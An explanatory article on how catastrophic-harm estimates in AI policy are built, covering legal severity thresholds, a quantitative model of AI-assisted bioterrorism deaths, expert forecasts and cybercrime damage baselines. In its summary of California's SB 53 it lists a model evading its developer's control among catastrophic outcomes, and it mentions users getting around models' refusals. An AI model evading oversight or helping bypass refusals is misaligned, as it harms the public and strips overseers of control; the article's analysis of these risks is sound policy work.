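# Catastrophic-harm estimates in AI policy debates: how they are built, what drives them and how they are contested

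## What is a catastrophic-harm estimate, and where does AI policy use one?

A catastrophic-harm estimate is a number for how likely a very severe harm is, how large it would be, or both. Safety researchers, AI companies, trade associations and legislators all use such numbers in debates over AI rules, and the numbers differ in what they measure as well as in size. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Researchers who model AI-assisted bioterrorism estimate an expected number of deaths a year. A California law in force since January 2026 sets a threshold of harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

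As they stand, these figures have no common scale. Hubinger's figure is a probability. A figure in deaths a year already has a probability multiplied into it. California's threshold sets how bad an event must be for the law to count it, but not how likely such an event is.

### Five kinds of estimate

An invented example helps to distinguish the kinds of estimate. Suppose that, with a certain AI system in general use, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone releases an engineered pathogen and kills 1 million people, and that without the system the chance would be 1 in 2,500.

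The 1 in 1,000 is the *probability of an event*, which means little without a time period. If the annual chance stays the same and the years are independent, it grows to about 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century. The 1 million deaths are the *size of a scenario loss*, the damage if the event happens. Multiplying the two gives the *expected annual harm*, here 1,000 deaths a year. Where several outcomes are possible, expected harm is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

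To find the uplift, the increase in risk due to AI, we subtract the baseline, the harm that would exist without the system. The baseline is 1 million deaths times 1 in 2,500, or 400 deaths a year, which leaves an uplift of 600 deaths a year. An advocate can describe this uplift as a 150% rise in risk or as a rise of 0.06 percentage points, and the two descriptions leave very different impressions.

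Real models split the sum further. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from each route of attack *j* as

E[H_j] = N_j × P_j × h_j

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm from a success. They compute this with AI and without it, subtract, and add up the differences over all routes. AI can raise any of the three factors. In their main calculations for cyberattacks Anterola and colleagues let the number of attempts rise, and for some attackers the success rate too, but hold the harm per success fixed. That is an assumption that AI makes attacks more frequent without making each one worse, and a different choice would give a different total.

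The fifth kind is the *cost of a rule*, and it mostly comes from the other side of the debate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the US federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group's chief economist attributes to faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. Like an estimate of AI harm, it has a baseline, a change from that baseline and a price attached to the change.

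Comparing 600 deaths with a sum of money requires putting a dollar value on them. Governments use the value of a statistical life, which, despite its name, is a price for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million. US federal agencies have in recent years used values of roughly $10 million to $14 million. At $10 million, the 600 additional deaths come to $6 billion a year, and a rule that removed the whole uplift for less than $6 billion a year would pass a simple cost-benefit test. The method is based on choices people make about small risks to themselves, such as the extra pay they want for a dangerous job, so applying it to the death of a whole population extends it far beyond the choices it is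 based on.

### Averages, ranges and ignorance

In the example, a million people die in one year out of 1,000 and nobody dies in the other 999. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is 1,000 deaths a year, although no single year could have that toll. The median, the middle outcome when all are ranked, is zero. Both figures are correct, but they differ because harms of this sort have a long tail (the rare, very large outcomes at the end of the distribution), which accounts for nearly all of the mean and does not affect the median.

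The example so far has treated the yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 as known, but it never is. Estimates therefore involve both randomness and ignorance. Research can reduce ignorance about whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, but the year of an attack would still be random even if everyone agreed on the odds. Thirty years without an attack is only weak evidence about which figure is right, because it has a 97% chance of occurring if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and still a 74% chance if it is 1 in 100.

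Estimators express their uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the yearly probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and 90% sure that the death toll would lie between 100,000 and 10 million, with the earlier values in the middle of each range. She can combine the two with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a probability and a death toll at random, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, half of the results fall below 1,000 expected deaths a year, 90% lie between about 40 and 26,000, and the mean is about 7,100.

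The analyst's expected harm has risen sevenfold, although she has learned nothing new about the danger. It rose because she allowed for each input being ten times too low or ten times too high, and the possibility of a much larger harm raises the average more than the possibility of a much smaller one lowers it. She could honestly publish either the median of 1,000 or the mean of 7,100, but a reader who saw only one would not know how much the two differ. The simulation also covers only the uncertainties she programmed into it. If the attackers most likely to succeed would also kill the most people, the inputs are correlated and the true spread is wider.

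### Severity thresholds in American law

Most of the numbers in law are much simpler than this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, supplies the definition that other American texts now copy. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

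- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment in March 2026 replaced that definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The current statute, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches SB 53 almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027. An Illinois law with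 a virtually identical definition takes effect the same day, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports.

The source of the figures is less clear. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the findings at the start of the enacted text include no derivation of 50, 100 or $1 billion. The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion do not imply a value per life, because the act joins them with "or" and counts serious injuries along with deaths. Their ratio is $20 million a person, somewhat above the usual values of a statistical life. SB 53 requires a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but that review does not extend to the harm figures.

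The threshold mainly determines what developers must write about. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a framework for finding and managing catastrophic risks, and to summarize their assessments when they release a model. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act doesn't require a probability at any point. A 1-in-10 yearly chance of an incident that kills 60 people and a 1-in-a-million chance of the same incident both meet the severity threshold. Only the words "foreseeable and material" could distinguish them, and the act doesn't define either term numerically.

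The single-incident condition excludes harm that accumulates across many small events. A steady stream of small AI-assisted frauds could cost $5 billion a year, with near certainty, and never meet the definition. Anterola and colleagues face this problem when they compare their results with the $1 billion threshold in SB 53, because they add up expected harm over a year and over many attacks, while the threshold applies to one event. The comparison gives a sense of scale at best.

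Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress under which the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, near-term and met California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that these conditions were met, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The "near-term" requirement sets a rough period but leaves the judge to decide how probable the harm must be, a question that would be hard to avoid in a case about halting a product.

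### The EU code and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for providers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under that chapter. The chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains no figure for deaths or damage. Signatories instead commit to building scenarios for each large-scale risk, modelling them with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimating both the probability and the severity of harm.

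The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of percentages paired with a range of euros, or verbal, such as "unlikely" paired with "high impact". Each provider then defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. The code therefore covers likelihood, which the American statutes address with only two adjectives. But each provider chooses the unit, format and limit, so two companies could follow the code faithfully and produce estimates that can't be compared.

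Companies' frameworks also set different thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, at least a hundred times California's figure. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of three companies' frameworks on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, but gives no figure for "severe". OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold. A model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, without reaching DeepMind's, because the expected harm from an ability depends on how many people get access to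 it, try to misuse it and succeed.

### Five questions for any estimate

Readers first need to know which event an estimate refers to, because "catastrophe" can mean anything from 51 serious injuries to extinction. Summaries blur even the legal definitions. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison table gives California's threshold as "50+ deaths", which leaves out serious injuries.

An estimate also needs to state the period it covers. The Los Angeles Times gave Hubinger's 10% estimate as "within the next decade" in the article and "this decade" in the summary above it. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 would be more than 2% a year.

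A catastrophic-harm estimate needs a baseline for comparison. SB 53 has a crude one: it excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type. But a model can "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened anyway, so the definition does not measure uplift. Estimates of what rules cost also need a baseline that fits the policy in question. CCIA's $600 billion estimate is for overriding state laws. It does not apply to the leading House bill as its sponsors were rewriting it by November 2026, because Broadband Breakfast reported that the new version would let stronger state laws survive.

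Baker Botts found no case so far of widespread deaths or of damage above $1 billion among the incidents that leading AI companies have disclosed. Catastrophic-harm estimates therefore cannot rely on counts of past cases, and their inputs have to come from related records, laboratory tests or judgment. Anterola and colleagues, for example, describe their parameter values as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration.

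Estimates also differ in the range they give. One estimate puts the damage from cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the upper bound is ten times the lower. An estimate of "more than 10%" gives only a lower bound.

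## How is an estimate of deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism put together?

AI companies test whether their models can help people with laboratory biology, but a test score does not give the chance of an epidemic. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, who works at the AI policy research institute GovAI, tries to work out that chance from test results. His model multiplies six inputs to estimate deaths per year.

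The model covers only epidemics that a "lone wolf" starts on purpose with an engineered virus. A lone wolf is one person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic counts if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model excludes larger groups, states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, so Righetti regards his result as closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

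His main scenario has two conditions. In a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months is ten percentage points higher with AI, and a panel of national security judges rates the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. If both happened and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%, and yearly deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The comparison group in his trial would have the internet and AI models about as capable as those of 2023, so the baseline already includes some help from AI.

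### Six inputs and three groups of people

The formula is

deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

and Righetti works through it separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and other people. Where AI changes an input, the table gives the value before and after.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
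|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| E: chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
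| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The first and last rows have the best evidence. To count science graduates, Righetti starts with about 435,000 US degrees a year. He multiplies by 25 for the graduating classes still of working age (older classes were smaller, and their skills may have faded), by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to scale from the US to the world. The product is about 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million. He bases his estimate of deaths on the record of natural epidemics, which gives a 90% credible interval of 100,000 to 10 million.

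Estimating the rows in between takes far more judgment. For laboratory success, an earlier expert panel estimated a 55–75% chance for highly skilled people and 0–5% for novices, while a larger survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Error rates from surgery and other skilled work gave even lower figures for novices. Righetti settled on 1% for science graduates, with an interval from 0.1% to 4%. For practical obstacles, his evidence included a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, in which 10 of 48 individuals seeking biological agents succeeded.

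The 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic comes from multiplying three rougher guesses (40%, 50% and 80%), whose exact product is 16%. Righetti leaves out part of the reasoning because it is sensitive, and offers it only to some decision-makers. That is a sensible precaution, but most readers can't check the figure as a result.

### Rebuilding the yearly probability by hand

One row of the published summary table is mislabeled. Righetti describes O there as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", and gives 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups. Read literally, this means PhDs would fail twice as often as everyone else, but he argues that they would find the obstacles easier. In his detailed table for this input, he labels the same quantity a success rate and gives 65% for PhDs and 26% for the others.

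The baseline total is about 0.17% whether O is read as labelled or as the share who get through, so the labelling error shows only in the AI scenario. There, the literal reading gives a yearly chance of about 2.4%, more than twice the published figure. O therefore enters the product as the share who get through. Its value is less certain than the tables suggest, because the accompanying text mentions raising the novices' rate to 50%, which would make the result with AI about 2% a year.

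The baseline calculation for science graduates starts with 20 million people. If 1% of them could make the virus and 26% of those would overcome the practical obstacles, 52,000 remain. If 0.03 per million of those try in a given year, they account for 0.0016 attacks a year. The calculation is the same for the other groups.

| Group | Able people, baseline | Attacks a year, baseline | Able people, with AI | Attacks a year, with AI |
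|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 20,100 | 0.0060 | 40,200 | 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 52,000 | 0.0005 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
| Total | 124,100 | 0.0081 | 1,132,200 | 0.0568 |

One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly probability is 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with AI. Righetti has 0.15% and 1.05%.

Rounding explains some of the gap. The rest arises because his figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 random draws, while several of the single values in his table are closer to the mean of their range than to its median. In skewed distributions like these, the mean is higher than the median, so multiplying those values tends to give a result above the simulated median. The discrepancy is larger in his count of able people. He lists 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 science graduates and 49,000 others, which add up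 to 171,000, but reports a total of 89,000. These numbers are consistent if the three subtotals are means and the total is a median.

### Why the risk rises sevenfold

At baseline, biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about three quarters of the risk. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 60% of the risk. There are more than a hundred of them for every PhD, so a modest success rate among them adds more risk than a high rate among the PhDs. The following results were calculated by hand, making the changes one after another.

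| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Other people's rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.57% |
| PhDs' rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Willingness to attack doubles among science graduates and others | 1.14% |

The trial in the scenario would measure only the first of these changes. Righetti adds the other three by judgment. The rise for other people appears in his tables without explanation. For the remaining two, he argues in a footnote that an AI that helps graduates this much would probably help PhDs somewhat too, and that people who know AI has improved their chances might be more willing to try. The increase in willingness is plausible, but it is a guess about psychology and accounts for nearly half of the total rise. Without it, the yearly chance with AI would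 be about 0.7%. One of his reviewers considered raising the willingness figures but decided that doing so was too speculative.

The fraction of the rise attributed to willingness depends on the order in which the changes are made. Doubling willingness at the baseline, before AI has made anyone more able, adds only 0.04 percentage points. Doubling it after the other changes adds 0.45 points, because the doubling then applies to about ten times as many able people outside the PhD group.

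Righetti finds the same interaction in his simulations. If laboratory success among science graduates rises to 10% and nothing else changes, deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness rises, to 1 per million, deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise to those levels, deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

AI's help with planning, by contrast, has no effect on the total, even though it is half of the scenario. O stays at 26% because Righetti assumes that AI's planning advice roughly offsets an expected fall in practical success. The few graduates who can make a virus today must be unusually capable, so they would also do better than most at the practical side. Once AI lets more ordinary people through the laboratory stage, the success rate on the practical side should fall.

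The estimate also implicitly assumes that real attackers would persist as long as the trial's participants. The trial would pay participants to succeed over three months, so most would presumably stay. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about 32% would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. If only a third of real attackers last three months, ten extra successes per hundred participants might mean three or four per hundred attackers. Laboratory success among science graduates would then rise to about 4%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to 0.7%, even with the doubled willingness. This correction is probably too large, because attackers who continued beyond three months would do better than the trial's participants.

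Willingness is the weakest input. The interval for science graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a hundredfold range. For one comparison, Righetti counts 32 plots to assassinate US presidents since the Second World War. The main text gives this as 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, while an appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years. The appendix is right, because an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years makes about 14 billion person-years. In the same appendix, he estimates overall willingness at one in a billion, thirty times lower than the rate for science graduates in the main table.

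If willingness were thirty times lower for science graduates and others, and still doubled with AI, the hand calculation would give 0.12% without AI and 0.27% with it. Almost all the remaining risk would come from PhDs. A lower rate also fits the historical record more easily. If people who would fail are as willing to try as people who would succeed, the main table implies two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, or about 80 in three decades. A database Righetti consulted lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents from 1993 to 2024.

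He would reply that public records miss many plots that police stopped early or that the plotters abandoned. Public records show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, while some specialists he interviewed estimated that more than ten people a year intend to use it. An undercount that large would be enough to reconcile the two rates, but nobody has shown that plots involving epidemic viruses are undercounted to that extent.

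### Which average: 2,000 deaths or 9,000?

Multiplying a 0.15% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000. The inputs again mix means and medians. A log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten) with 90% of its weight between 100,000 and 10 million has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so the model's 2.5 million is roughly a mean. The 2,000 is a median, according to the notes to Righetti's charts, although he calls it "expected deaths". That term usually refers to the mean, which is much higher here.

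The published intervals allow a rough reconstruction. In a log-normal distribution the 90% interval spans 3.29 standard deviations on the logarithmic scale, so

σ = ln(upper bound ÷ lower bound) ÷ 3.29

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

At baseline, the interval runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year, which implies a σ of about 1.67 and a mean four times the median. With AI, the interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and the mean is 4.1 times the median. Multiplying the published medians by these ratios gives means of about 8,000 deaths a year at baseline and 58,000 with AI. The geometric midpoints of the intervals fit the bounds better than the published medians do, and using them instead gives means of about 9,000 and 79,000.

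Measured by the difference between the means, the added harm would then be 50,000 to 70,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 for the published medians. Righetti follows US government practice in valuing a death at $8.75 million, and so values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per death, the difference between the means is worth roughly $440 billion to $610 billion a year.

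These larger figures are an illustration and shouldn't replace Righetti's. About half of each fitted mean comes from the highest 5% of outcomes, which the published interval doesn't cover. A log-normal curve also has no upper limit, whereas Righetti fits most of his probability inputs to distributions that cannot exceed 100%. Still, the curve chosen for the final result explains only part of the multiplier. Fitting the yearly probabilities alone gives means of about 0.4% and 3.4%, or about 10,000 and 86,000 deaths when multiplied by 2.5 million.

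Whether the estimate includes the very worst epidemics makes a similar difference. Righetti compared several distributions of epidemic deaths, from historical studies and from forecasters, and most had averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. He warned his reviewers about this effect with a made-up log-normal distribution in which 90% of outcomes fall between 100,000 and 10 million deaths. Its average is 2.7 million, but excluding the one outcome in twenty above 10 million lowers it to 1.7 million.

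In his second scenario, AI or other technology also helps to find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises a little further, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. Most of that increase comes from his raising the average death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million and the upper end of its range to 100 million.

The dollar value assigned to each death is also debatable. Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible for deaths around the world. One value he lists, $3 million, would reduce the $100 billion figure to about $36 billion.

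### Reviewers and a larger survey

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Righetti chose experts whose published views differed. Each reviewer read a draft, entered a range for every input in an interactive version of the model, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's result. Righetti advised reviewers to spend about five hours on the task.

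Based on the experts' median answers, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Both results with AI are lower than Righetti's but well within his intervals. The experts thought AI would enable fewer people than he estimated. Their median for the number of capable people rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000.

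The closeness of these medians is weaker support than it appears, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Individual answers also varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same input did not overlap. The group's ranges widened along the chain of estimates, from about a factor of ten for the number of potential attackers to a factor of a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a factor of a thousand for deaths.

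A larger survey used people who had not seen the model. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. In a conditional forecast, which assumed that AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, their median rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

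The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% assuming that AI companies would stop users from getting around their models' refusals and that the law would require makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In the experts' judgment, these safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. The safeguards also included keeping the most advanced models proprietary, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey. The 0.4% estimate therefore does not apply if anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals.

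The survey and Righetti's estimate measure different risks and are not independent, so the survey's rise from 0.3% to 1.5% does not confirm his rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. The survey covers every epidemic that humans cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by states, but its minimum death toll is ten times higher. Righetti is an author of both, and he drew on the survey's answers when choosing several of his inputs, although he says he did not know its overall risk figure when he made his own estimate.

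Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This doesn't necessarily make 1.5% the experts' estimate of the real-world risk. Someone who doesn't expect AI to pass a test until the 2030s may assume that any AI that passes it by early 2026 would also be far more capable in other ways, and may be forecasting the danger from that more capable system. The early result is stronger evidence that the experts underestimated the pace of AI progress than that they now think the risk is five times as high.

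### The case that the evidence is too thin

Before either exercise appeared, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on whether AI makes biological attacks easier and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concern. The first study it discusses had small groups of students plan an attack with chatbots and reported alarming results, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. The research organisation RAND included such a group in a study with 45 participants and found that teams with a chatbot did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI tested 100 people and found no statistically significant advantage, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving enough detail to judge it.

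Peppin and colleagues also objected to what these studies measured. Finding information is an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to release the biological agent. They knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at those later stages. They asked for analysis of all the stages, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people had the necessary skills and access to materials.

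Some of this is out of date, because the experiments used models of the GPT-4 generation. The paper did not rule out that later systems would be more dangerous. Finding no significant difference was also weak evidence of safety, because a study with a few dozen participants can easily miss a real but moderate effect. Righetti's model does follow the whole chain. His baseline of 89,000 capable people is three times the number the paper cited, though the lower end of his interval, 23,000, is below that number.

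A critic who accepts Righetti's multiplication can still object that three of the six inputs are mostly opinion. Righetti himself rates the available evidence as low for laboratory success, willingness and the chance that a release starts an epidemic. His defence is that decision-makers will act on some view of these quantities anyway, and that writing the numbers down lets others see and change them. That is a good argument for publishing the model, but not for trusting its estimate of 14,000 deaths over one several times smaller or larger.

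Of the three, laboratory success is the one that experiments can test most directly. A randomized trial has since tested novices in a real laboratory, and after seeing the results most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The same forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, an outbreak would be about twice as likely. In Righetti's estimate, multiplying laboratory success by five for everyone except PhDs, and changing nothing else, also roughly doubles the yearly chance, from 0.16% to 0.33%.

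Trials can't measure willingness in the same way. Righetti expects it to be harder to narrow down than the other inputs, but thinks government agencies with access to private information may have more ways to do so.

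## How much of a cyber damage estimate comes from its baseline and its definition of damage?

Righetti had to build the baseline of his bioterrorism model largely from judgment, because so few people have attempted an attack of that kind. Cybercrime happens every day, so analysts can start from actual losses and ask how much AI would add to them:

added damage a year = baseline damage a year × percentage increase due to AI

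If the baseline is ten times too high, the estimate of added damage will be too, and published baselines differ by much more than that. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, examined 27 estimates for GovAI and found that figures in circulation range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate is about $500 billion.

### Three totals and what they count

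At the high end, *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), from the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures, puts cybercrime damage at $10.5 trillion for 2025. The FBI publishes a much lower figure, which includes only losses that victims report.

| Total | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| FBI: $16.6 billion in 2024 | Money that victims, mostly American, reported losing | Adding up complaints |
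| Lukosiute and colleagues: $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion | Losses of individuals and businesses worldwide, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence | Scaling up two surveys and adding half of all security spending |
| Cybersecurity Ventures: $10.5 trillion in 2025 | Theft and fraud, lost productivity, stolen intellectual property, clean-up, fines and harm to reputation | Predicting growth from earlier estimates |

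The FBI received nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024, and about 256,000 of them involved a loss of money. Most victims never file a complaint. A head of the FBI's complaint center once estimated that 10% to 12% do, though the basis for that figure is unclear. Lukosiute and colleagues show how treating the complaints as a sample of world cybercrime produces a global estimate. Multiplying the $16.6 billion in reported losses by 10 for unreported losses, and by 3.8 for the size of the world economy relative to that of the US, gives about $630 billion. If victims reported 90% of losses instead of 10%, the estimate would be only $70 billion.

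The FBI data, with a tenfold correction, imply losses of $630 billion. That figure is higher than GovAI's $500 billion total even though it leaves out the costs of response and defence. Those costs make up about $225 billion of GovAI's total, so its estimate of direct losses is roughly $275 billion, less than half the corrected FBI figure.

Cybersecurity Ventures describes its $10.5 trillion figure as a prediction. It starts from $3 trillion in 2015 and grows by 12% a year to $6 trillion in 2021, then by 15% a year. The firm also defines damage more broadly than Lukosiute and colleagues do. But for the definition alone to explain the gap between the two estimates, the harms that Lukosiute and colleagues leave out would have to reach $10 trillion a year, which is 20 times the harms they include and close to a tenth of world economic output. They accept that unmeasured harms, such as lost trust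 and damage to national security, may well exceed the direct costs, but a factor of 20 is much harder to believe.

Some very large estimates measure potential rather than actual losses from cyberattacks. Three models in a 2018 RAND report give totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two include no probability of an attack, and the second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes losses from about 900 incidents, most of them unusually severe, and applies them to whole industries. RAND's researchers were not trying to measure actual yearly losses, so using these totals as a baseline treats a worst case as a typical year.

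Lukosiute and colleagues point out that security companies also gain publicity from large numbers. In an appendix to a companion report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) trace many of the largest damage figures from before 2005 to one security firm, mi2g, which used a proprietary model. mi2g's data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of hundreds of American IT professionals found a 1.6-fold rise. Applied to the same 1999 figure, mi2g's increase gives $120 billion in damage for 2003 and the survey's gives $4 billion.

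An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to ask how a figure was calculated and how likely the event is, though it does not prove the figure wrong. In August 2026 Centrii, a firm that assesses cyber risk for energy companies, estimated that an attack on the batteries that support the Texas grid would cause $12 billion to $65 billion in damage. It compared this with the $800 million to $2.8 billion cost of bringing the batteries up to a security standard, Batteries International reported. Whether the upgrade is worth the money depends on how likely the attack is. If the chance is 1% a year, the expected damage is $120 million to $650 million a year.

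### How two surveys became $500 billion

Only seven of the 27 estimates already existed. Lukosiute and colleagues derived the other 20 from surveys, complaint records, cryptocurrency payments and similar data. They then added up figures from the sources they trusted most for three kinds of cost, rather than averaging the results. These figures were $200 billion for businesses, $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for defence.

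The business figure starts with a 2025 British government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year 43% had noticed a breach or attack, 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome, and the worst incident had cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. Multiplied together and converted to dollars, these come to about $727 per firm, counting the unaffected ones. The next steps scale that up:

$727 × 3 × 1.4 million × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $176 billion

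The 1.4 million is the number of British firms with employees. Multiplying by 1.8 extends the result to the public sector, and multiplying by 32 extends it from Britain to the world in proportion to economic output. Lukosiute and colleagues then round up to $200 billion. The 1.8 is probably too high, because it is based on government spending as a share of the economy, and much of that spending is pensions and benefits that people then spend in the private sector.

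The factor of 3 matters more. The survey asked only about each firm's worst incident, so Lukosiute and colleagues had to guess how much the other incidents added. The factor would be 1 if the worst incident were the only cost, and 20 if each of the roughly 20 attacks in an average year were as bad as the worst. They think the true factor is nearer 1, which seems right, but the two extremes give business losses of about $59 billion and $1.2 trillion. The higher figure exceeds the top of their interval for all cybercrime.

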